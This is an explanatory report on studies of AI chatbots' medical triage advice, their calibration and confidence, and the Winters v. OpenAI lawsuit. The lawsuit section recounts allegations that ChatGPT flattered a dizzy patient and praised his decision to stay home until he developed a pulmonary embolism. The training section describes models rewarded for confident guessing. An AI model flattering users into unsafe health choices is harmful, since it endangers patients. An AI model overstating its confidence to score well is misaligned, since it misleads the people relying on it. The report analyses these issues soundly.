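The team also tested the effect of family or friends playing down the symptoms. In borderline cases, such a remark raised the share of responses that differed from the usual advice from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). The paper reports an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), but the raw counts give only about 4.5. The higher figure comes from a statistical model that compares responses within the same case, and the two can differ this much when some cases shift far more easily than others.

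The study did not find that a friend's dismissive remark makes ChatGPT Health miss far more emergencies, although the odds ratio of 11.7 could suggest this. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of all 480 borderline responses, 3 recommended less urgent care than the physicians considered safe. In urgent cases with one correct answer, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (15 of 112) than without it (20 of 112), a difference that chance could easily explain.

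In one of the borderline cases, a patient has a swollen calf after a long flight, which suggests a blood clot. The case resembles the sore calf from the beginning of this report. The physicians accepted either seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or going to the emergency room immediately. ChatGPT Health's advice stayed within that range in 382 of the 384 responses to cases of this type. Advice to wait until Monday would have been acceptable on a Saturday evening, but on a Thursday it would have exceeded the 48-hour limit.

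The team also tested whether ChatGPT would show its "Help is available" banner, which links to a crisis line, in seven cases involving suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 conversations. The paper's abstract emphasises that it appeared more often when patients had no specific method in mind, but the difference is modest. It appeared in 23 of 96 conversations for patients who had active suicidal thoughts but no method, and in 16 of 96 for those who had thought of one. The bigger problem is that the banner's appearance was unpredictable. In one case, it appeared in all 16 conversations without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal ones, although the results had no bearing on the patient's risk.

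### One letter or a conversation

OpenAI called the study "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in real situations, according to Healthcare Brew. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The researchers ruled out such conversations by instructing ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in no more than 150 words and choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first.

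The journal's reviewers had raised similar objections. One thought the prompts didn't resemble what a patient would write, and suggested letting the model answer freely. Another pointed out that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than consult ChatGPT. In their published reply, Ramaswamy and colleagues defended the fixed format as a way to isolate the effects of race, gender and the other variations, and acknowledged that they had tried only one prompt template.

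They also argued that the vignettes were a best case, because if ChatGPT Health under-triages emergencies when it has clean clinical information, it is unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages of real users. Their own results don't support this. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the ketoacidosis patient in 5 of 16 responses when it had laboratory results, and in none of 16 when it had only symptoms. Missing information can make a model more cautious, which helps in an emergency.

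In March 2026, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, by Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, tested the objection about format. Coiera does not simply defend the industry; he had earlier criticised Babylon's tests for favouring its software. The team tested five newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 cases of its own. Average accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% when the models received ordinary patient messages and could answer freely.

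The effect on asthma was much larger. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they were given the same clinical facts but could answer in their own words, both recommended it in all 25. The letter format can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a user who reads "go to the emergency room now" will probably go, whichever letter the model would have picked.

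But the team also ran the Mount Sinai prompts themselves, and those results make the conclusion less clear. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care. The last two columns use the Mount Sinai vignettes without test results.

| | Own asthma case, letter | Own asthma case, free answer | Mount Sinai asthma, letter | Mount Sinai ketoacidosis, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
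| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| ChatGPT Health | – | – | 1 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

GPT-5.2 scored badly on one set of letter questions and perfectly on the other, and Claude Opus 4.6 did the reverse. If the format alone caused the failures, both models should have struggled with both sets. When the team gradually removed the constraints from the Mount Sinai prompts, some models improved and others got worse. The paper's title is therefore too strong. Its evidence supports the narrower conclusion that small changes in how researchers ask can change a model's triage score from near zero to perfect.

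Free-form answers are also harder to score. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a proposed test for medical chatbots, gives the example of a reply about dizziness that combines self-care tips, advice to seek urgent care under certain conditions and a request for more information. To score such a reply, a grader has to decide which of these is the recommendation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the models they were testing, as graders. The two agreed on 94.7% of replies, but both might interpret a hedged reply more generously than a frightened patient would.

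### The models that came next

Fraile Navarro and colleagues, who could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, tested the companies' models directly, without whatever instructions and safeguards OpenAI had added to the product. Their results suggest that newer models can recognise these emergencies, but do not show how often ChatGPT Health now does.

OpenAI has since replaced the model that the Mount Sinai team tested. Free users got GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, and by July paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to health questions higher than answers written by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The panel also found that the model missed fewer warning signs and less often failed to ask for missing information than the older models or the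 physicians who wrote answers.

These are the right improvements to look for after the asthma result, and getting physicians to prefer a model's answers to those of other physicians is a high bar. But the announcement doesn't include an under-triage rate for emergencies, and the raters judged the answers without seeing what users did after reading them.

### Better alone than with a person

The best evidence on what users do comes from a randomized trial led by the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom each received up to two of ten written medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose the care they needed on a five-level scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on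 the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used an assistant based on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

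| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right care | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% |

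People who used an assistant chose the right care no more often than the control group. The control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out important details, and only 7 of those 16 users supplied more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked for the missing details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. The models' advice also changed with small differences in wording. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

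On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 35% of participants listed one afterwards, so at least half of the people who had seen a relevant condition left it out. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were correct, so they were hardly better at choosing from the model's suggestions than if they had picked at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but how confident a model sounds is a poor guide to whether it is right.

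Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. The models usually passed medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases they scored above 80% on these questions while fewer than 20% of participants succeeded with the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right care 57% of the time, compared with 43% for real participants, and their scores barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

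The trial took place between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. OpenAI told OPB that it had since fixed some of the problems. Newer models that ask better questions could reduce the first loss, and clearer answers could reduce the second, but measuring by how much would take another trial with people. On their own, the models nearly always named a relevant condition but chose the right care only 56% of the time on average, so perfect communication would have raised participants' scores for choosing care by only about 13 percentage points.

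The control group had the health service's website, which gives advice on when to seek care. The trial shows that these assistants were no better than an ordinary web search for people in Britain, which is less damning than if they had been no better than no help at all. As in the trial of Ada and ChatGPT, none of the participants were ill.

### How good must the advice be?

An assistant can miss some emergencies and still do good, if people would have missed more without it. Let s be the share of people with an emergency whom the assistant tells to go to hospital, f the share of those people who go, and g the share who go even though the assistant told them to wait. Then

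share who go = s × f + (1 − s) × g

Suppose f is 85%, g is 40%, and 68% of people would have gone even if they had received no advice. The 68% is about how often laypeople recognised emergencies in Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel's review of symptom checkers. The first two values of s below come from the Mount Sinai test, and the third is invented.

| Emergencies the assistant sends to hospital | People who go with the assistant | People who go without it |
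|---|---|---|
| 48% (asthma and ketoacidosis) | 62% | 68% |
| 83% (all six emergencies) | 77% | 68% |
| 95% | 83% | 68% |

The assistant does more good than harm in these emergencies if s is above 62%. The threshold is lower for people who are less likely to seek care, perhaps because they can't afford it. If only 50% of them would have gone to hospital without advice, an assistant that sent 23% of emergencies there would still help slightly. The calculation doesn't account for unnecessary visits, which would raise the threshold.

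The studies so far measure different parts of this formula. The Mount Sinai team measured the model's skill by estimating s for messages that doctors had written. Transcripts like those from the Oxford trial can show what the model advises ordinary people, who leave things out. To learn f and g, researchers have to observe what people do with the advice, and they need a control group to learn what people would have done without it. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, who discussed both studies in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, considers real-world triage the decisive test and thinks human clinicians are still better at it.

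### Trials with real patients

The newest trials involve people with health concerns of their own. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 American adults in the Google Health app. It compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an assistant that took users through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. People who used the structured versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations rated the structured versions more comprehensive than the plain chatbot, better suited to each patient, and about as safe.

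This is encouraging, because fixed steps address the problem that users don't know what to mention. However, participants answered the survey right after the conversation, before they could know whether it had helped at the appointment. Every group used AI, so the trial can't show whether a chatbot is better than a handwritten list of questions. Preparing for an appointment is also a safer task than triage, because the person has already decided to see a doctor.

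*Directional AI Advice* (2026) goes further by measuring what patients did. In this field experiment, researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot and compared everyone who had access with everyone who did not, as in the Dutch trial of a skin app. Dividing the overall difference by the share of patients who used the chatbot because they had access gives an estimate of the effect on those users. If access reduced some behaviour by 5 percentage points and half the patients used the chatbot because of it, the effect on those users would be a reduction of about 10 points.

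Access to the chatbot reduced patients' compliance, both intended and actual. The paper attributes the direction of the effects to the defensive guardrails developers build into their models, and warns that developers' goals may differ from a health system's needs. Lower compliance could be good if a doctor prescribed an unnecessary drug, but dangerous if the patient needed it. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to judge whether each patient's treatment was necessary, as well as whether the patient followed it.

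## Whether an assistant's stated confidence matches its accuracy

One participant in the Oxford trial explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". That would be a good reason if assistants sounded confident only when they were usually right. Researchers can check this much as they would check a glucose forecast, by collecting many answers and comparing the assistant's confidence with the share of answers that are correct. This requires expressing confidence as a number, which researchers can get from a language model in several ways.

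### Three ways to get a probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Researchers can combine these probabilities into a score for the whole answer, but the score measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the claim is true. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", a kind of poisoning. The model gave the first token, "Ant", a very low probability, but once it had written that, it gave the rest of the phrase a very high one. The wrong diagnosis therefore had a high average, 0.754.

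Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. This measures consistency, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. If a patient reports only a fever, a model may answer "flu" nearly every time because flu is common in its training data, even though a cold or pneumonia would fit just as well.

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. The reply, such as "80%" or "fairly sure", is called its verbalized confidence. This method requires no access to the model's internal calculations, but the reply is itself generated text and can differ widely from the token probabilities.

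Because consumers see only the text, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users rely on stated confidence and hedging, even if token probabilities are more useful to researchers. Users who don't ask for a number have to judge the assistant's confidence from its tone.

All of these numbers describe confidence in an answer, not the risk of a disease. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that a sore calf is a muscle strain. The other 10% could be mostly blood clots or mostly harmless causes. In the earlier Babylon-style example, an urgent appointment was worthwhile once the chance of a clot exceeded 3.8%, so the user would need to know the chance of a clot even if the 90% were perfectly calibrated.

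### Expected calibration error

The most common summary of calibration for language models is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here are 100 invented answers in three bins.

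| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

ECE = 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.115

The typical gap is therefore 11.5 percentage points. Comparing average confidence (83.5%) with average accuracy (74%) would give only 9.5 points, because the underconfidence in the top row would cancel some of the overconfidence in the other rows.

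ECE depends partly on where the researchers draw the bins. It also doesn't measure discrimination, so a model whose confidence was 74% for every answer would get a perfect score of zero, much like the app that showed a 30% risk every evening. ECE is therefore best read alongside a measure of discrimination such as the c statistic, which here is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one.

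### Medical exam questions

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for an answer and a confidence score for each. The last column of this table shows how often each model was wrong despite a confidence of about 80% or more.

| | Correct | Average confidence | ECE | Wrong with high confidence |
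|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 0.040 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 0.119 | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 0.193 | 24.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 0.489 | 49.8% |

GPT-5 was only slightly more accurate than GPT-4o, but its stated confidence was a far better guide to whether it was right. About five in six of GPT-4o's mistakes came with high confidence, compared with one in five of GPT-5's.

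The team also added warnings to the questions, such as a note that the information might be insufficient for a certain diagnosis. Confidence changed little, which the team considered a failure. But accuracy also changed little, because the questions were the same. Only the overconfident models needed to become less confident, since GPT-5 was already well calibrated. The strongest warning helped GPT-4o slightly. Its average confidence fell from 90.9% to 89.5%, and its ECE fell from 0.119 to 0.079, partly because its accuracy rose by two percentage points.

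Another, more worrying test replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19.2% of the time, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. However, GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 86%, so GPT-5 gave more wrong answers but fewer highly confident wrong answers (18.6% of questions, against 42.8%). The test is somewhat unfair because the questions usually did contain enough information, so a model that had worked out the answer would have had no true option to choose. "None of the above" would have been a better replacement.

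Results on general questions suggest that an assistant's stated confidence is least reliable where users most need it. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that confidence averaged 88% while accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. A user with an unfamiliar symptom usually can't tell whether her question is hard.

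One test of stated confidence resembles a health prediction. Each model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from American life tables. Five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average confidence of 53.5%, compared with a true probability of 54.2%. The other six models averaged 66.5%, compared with a true probability of 52.8%. For the hardest version, a guess within one year, the average confidence across all models was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. Some models can therefore give good probabilities for a simple question with well-known statistics, but few questions about symptoms have comparable statistics.

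Consumers can't look up how well calibrated their assistant is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports for nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports covered dozens of tests of ability and safety, but none included a calibration figure.

### When the patient has told only part of the story

Patients often leave out information that exam questions would include, so Ren and colleagues built a benchmark that reveals each case gradually. Its 583 cases came from synthetic patients, doctor–patient dialogues, and licensing exam questions without the answer options. The team asked Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 for a diagnosis after showing them 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each case, and compared 27 ways of measuring confidence.

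GPT-4.1's accuracy rose steadily as it received more information, and so did the confidence it stated when asked directly. The correlation between the two was at least 0.98 in all three sets of cases. When GPT-4.1 instead listed several possible diagnoses with a probability for each, its confidence tracked accuracy much less closely, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.59. Methods based on token probabilities or repeated answers did well on some sets and badly on others.

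The correlation of 0.98 comes from only six levels of information and doesn't measure calibration. If accuracy rose in a straight line from 20% to 60% while confidence rose from 80% to 95%, the correlation would be perfect, but the model would be badly overconfident throughout. Stated confidence was also poor at separating right from wrong diagnoses on the exam cases. The benchmark does show that GPT-4.1's confidence changes with how much information it is given, which matters because the Oxford participants often began with incomplete descriptions.

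### Training that rewards a guess

A language model first learns to predict the next token in large amounts of text. This training favours accurate probabilities, because a model that gives 90% to a word that follows only 60% of the time scores worse than one that gives it 60%. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. This post-training usually rewards the answer without checking whether the confidence was justified. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 documented that post-training damaged calibration. They also describe a finding that assistants are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

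Tests add to the problem. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report, that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". With four options, a blind guess earns an average of 0.25 points and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so developers who train for high scores will get models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising confident errors. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, guessing pays only when

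p > k/(1 + k)

where p is the chance of being right. With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be correct. This is the decision threshold again, with k as the cost of a mistake.

The argument explains why models rarely decline to answer, and it is consistent with how rarely GPT-5 chose "insufficient information". It explains overconfidence less fully, because a model could guess and still state a confidence of 25%. Most tests don't score that number, so they give developers no reason to improve it.

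*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on questions about medical images. All were overconfident, with accuracies of 43% to 65% and average confidence of 64% to 95%. Larger models were no better calibrated than small ones. The gap between confidence and accuracy was wider for open questions than for those with fixed options, which is a bad sign for consumer use.

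In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained a small medical model, MedGemma, to state confidence that better matched its accuracy. They had it answer each question ten times and used the share of correct answers as the target for its stated confidence. If it was right six times out of ten, the training penalised it by the squared distance between its stated confidence and 60%. Other terms in the calculation discouraged extreme confidence and kept the answers from changing too much.

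| Test set | ECE before | ECE after | c statistic before | c statistic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training questions | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 |
| Different questions | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| Hardest questions | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |

On questions like those in training, expected calibration error (ECE) got slightly worse, but the model became far better at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. The Brier score, which reflects both qualities, fell from 0.219 to 0.111, a clear overall improvement. On the hardest questions, training removed much of the model's overconfidence, but its confidence still gave almost no indication of which answers were right, so a user could hardly tell which ones to doubt.

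### What people hear

A well-calibrated model helps users only if they can tell how uncertain it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to general knowledge and exam questions. Participants read each answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that it was correct. They couldn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

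That hidden confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with c statistics of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants, who saw only the ordinary explanations, scored about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. On the exam questions, they also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, less often than people might reasonably expect. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

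In another experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and whether the model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People rightly trusted the "not sure" answers less. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them recognise mistakes. The c statistic was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only the answer and a statement of confidence. A detailed reply about a sore calf may therefore reassure someone simply because it is detailed.

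The researchers then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the correct one. For a health question, though, knowing this is still useful, since the user can ask a doctor.

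In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors had also answered them. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and the team classed 56% as accurate and 44% as inaccurate. In one experiment, 96 people judged a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them.

| | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
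|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (out of 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People accepted 87% of the inaccurate answers as valid. As a test of accuracy, their yes-or-no judgements have a c statistic of only about 0.54. The comparison with doctors is less meaningful, because the doctors' replies were often hurried and badly written, and participants found them harder to understand. GPT-3 is also a very old model, and the participants were imagining someone else's problem. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be no easier to spot.

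### Disclaimers that disappeared

An assistant can also warn users with a general disclaimer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common medical questions, asking each question three times. The share of answers with a disclaimer, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

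The starting figure of 26.3% comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the rate also fell among OpenAI's models, to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. The team didn't count advice to consult a doctor, which may have remained common. They also tested the models through the companies' developer interfaces, so the consumer apps may have shown warnings that the study missed.

The disclaimers that have disappeared probably told users little about the particular answer they were reading, because their use evidently depended more on the subject than on the risk of error. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can also be dangerous.

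A warning helps users spot errors only if wrong answers are more likely than right ones to include it. Suppose 20% of an assistant's answers are wrong. If every answer has the same disclaimer, an answer with the disclaimer still has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the assistant instead writes "I'm not sure" in 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, an answer with that phrase has a 50% chance of being wrong, and an answer without it has about a 14% chance. Bringing back the old disclaimers would remind users that they aren't talking to a doctor, but it wouldn't help them decide which answers to check.

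### How HealthBench grades uncertainty

OpenAI lists "explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence" among its aims for health answers and measures progress partly with its own benchmark, HealthBench. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create the benchmark's 5,000 realistic conversations and about 48,000 grading criteria. GPT-4.1 grades answers against those criteria.

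*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that one of HealthBench's seven themes, responding under uncertainty, tests whether a model expresses uncertainty appropriately when the patient's situation is ambiguous or the medical evidence is weak. This is sensible to grade, and it covers open conversations that ECE can't easily handle. But the wording of each answer is graded separately, so an assistant could meet the criteria by writing "this is probably viral" in suitable places, whether the claims it called probable turned out right 55% or 95% of the time.

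OpenAI's overall scores rose from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3, a later reasoning model. Long answers can score higher, so newer results are often adjusted for length. With that adjustment, a preview of GPT-5.6 scored 57.0 in June 2026, according to LLMReference's leaderboard, *HealthBench*. This score can't be compared with the older ones. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations also raised trust, which makes the adjustment welcome. The leaderboard doesn't give separate scores for the uncertainty theme.

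An average can also hide unreliable answers, and a user who gets one answer can't know whether it is typical. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than the average, with particular weaknesses in emergencies and in asking for missing context.

### A percentage or a "possibly"

Numbers are less ambiguous than words. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) report in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also read "possible" as more likely when it refers to a more serious condition, such as deafness rather than insomnia, even if both are equally common. A user might therefore overestimate the chance of a "possible blood clot" and underestimate the chance of a "possible strain" in the same reply.

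A percentage suggests that someone has checked it. When a glucose app gives a 30% risk of low blood sugar, its maker can compare thousands of such forecasts with what happened. When an assistant gives a 30% chance of a blood clot, usually nobody has checked its estimates for people with that combination of symptoms, described in that way. Good calibration on exam questions is weak evidence that the estimate is reliable, because the exam supplied the facts and the possible answers. If the assistant takes the number from a study of similar patients, it can name the study and the group so that the user or her doctor can judge whether it applies. If the number is only the assistant's stated confidence, a precise figure such as 32% would be misleading, and even "about 30%" would need a warning that nobody has tested it.

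An assistant can describe its uncertainty specifically in words without claiming numerical precision. In MedConf, a method developed by Ren and colleagues, the model looks up the usual signs of the diagnosis it suspects and marks each one as present, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, it suggested appendicitis but gave a confidence of only 30 out of 100, because several decisive signs were missing. On the synthetic patients, with Llama 3.1, the method's c statistic was 0.129 higher than the average for the 27 earlier methods. The list of missing signs may be more useful to a patient than the score, because she can check some of them herself and tell the assistant what she finds.

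## Winters v. OpenAI and who is liable for a wrong prediction

A person harmed by following a confident but wrong answer can sue the AI company for damages. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on July 22, 2026. According to Quartz, The New York Times reported that this appears to be the first suit to allege that AI health advice directly harmed someone who had asked a chatbot medical questions.

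### Six weeks of dizziness

In Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), Winters' lawyers allege the following. Winters had a long-standing bowel condition and felt doctors had dismissed his symptoms. On June 4, 2025, he had a sudden dizzy spell at home and gave his blood pressure readings to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. Four days later he became so dizzy while preaching that he had to stop. An emergency crew examined him and told him he appeared stable.

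ChatGPT then told him he had dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It advised him to rest in a recliner and said his condition would become serious only after eight to ten more episodes. On June 10 he was too dizzy to stand and sent a photo from the floor. ChatGPT explained how to scoot back to the recliner but did not tell him to get help. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, it praised his "physiologically sound path to recovery".

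Winters called an ambulance on July 13, hours after ChatGPT had described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". The hospital found a massive pulmonary embolism, with blood clots in both lungs. His doctors thought lack of movement had probably caused it.

Winters makes eight claims. Two are for strict liability, under which he must show that a product was defective but not that the company was careless. Four are for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

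| Claim | What Winters alleges |
|---|---|
| Defective design (strict liability and negligence) | Memory, flattery and human-like language made him depend on ChatGPT |
| Failure to warn (strict liability and negligence) | OpenAI didn't adequately warn him about dangerous medical advice |
| Unlicensed practice of medicine (negligence) | ChatGPT diagnosed him and planned his treatment |
| Negligent undertaking (Altman only) | Altman took charge of safety testing and cut it from months to days |
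| Unfair competition | OpenAI misled consumers about reliability and safety |
| Invasion of privacy | ChatGPT interfered with his ability to make his own decisions |

He wants compensation and punitive damages. He also wants the court to order OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it, end conversations automatically when a user needs immediate medical help, and build in refusals for questions about diagnosis and treatment. The order would also require OpenAI to pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors found it safe.

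According to Quartz, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. He pointed to the terms of service and said that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs a doctor.

The case has since joined a group of suits called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, a law firm's briefing. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge had granted a petition to coordinate the first twelve suits and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that those twelve mostly concern psychological harm, such as delusions and suicide. A ruling in those suits on whether ChatGPT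 is a product would matter a great deal to Winters, but he will have to prove separately what caused his embolism.

### Did OpenAI owe him care?

To win a negligence claim, Winters must show that OpenAI owed him a duty of reasonable care. OpenAI has disputed owing such a duty in a Florida suit over a mass shooting. It argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is weaker against Winters, who was a paying customer and typed in his symptoms himself. OpenAI also knew that huge numbers of people asked ChatGPT about their health.

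OpenAI can more plausibly argue that it owed Winters only the care expected of a software company, not of a doctor. The claim about unlicensed medicine is meant to counter this argument. If a company breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, California courts presume that it was negligent. Winters relies on two such laws. One bans practising medicine without a licence, and a court would have to decide whether a company does that when its software writes a treatment plan. It helps Winters that ChatGPT allegedly told him when to take one prescription drug and approved a combination of two others. The second law bars AI systems from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. But it took effect in January 2026, almost six months after his embolism, so it probably can't help him.

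### A book, a chart or a product

Strict liability applies only to products, and American courts have long hesitated to treat information as one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an unrelated case despite the name, two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software might be more like a chart when it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

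By that reasoning, a glucose forecast is closer to a chart. ChatGPT's explanation of dysautonomia reads more like a page from a medical book, except that ChatGPT wrote it for one reader using his blood pressure readings.

A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot. She allowed the product claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas in its messages. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The company settled with five families in January 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff, so an appeals court is unlikely to review her ruling.

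This may explain why Winters' lawyers focus so much on memory, flattery and emotional language, which are design features. But the messages that allegedly kept him at home were medical statements. If the court separates design from content as strictly as the Florida judge did, Winters may have to show that the flattery, and not just the wrong diagnosis, hurt him.

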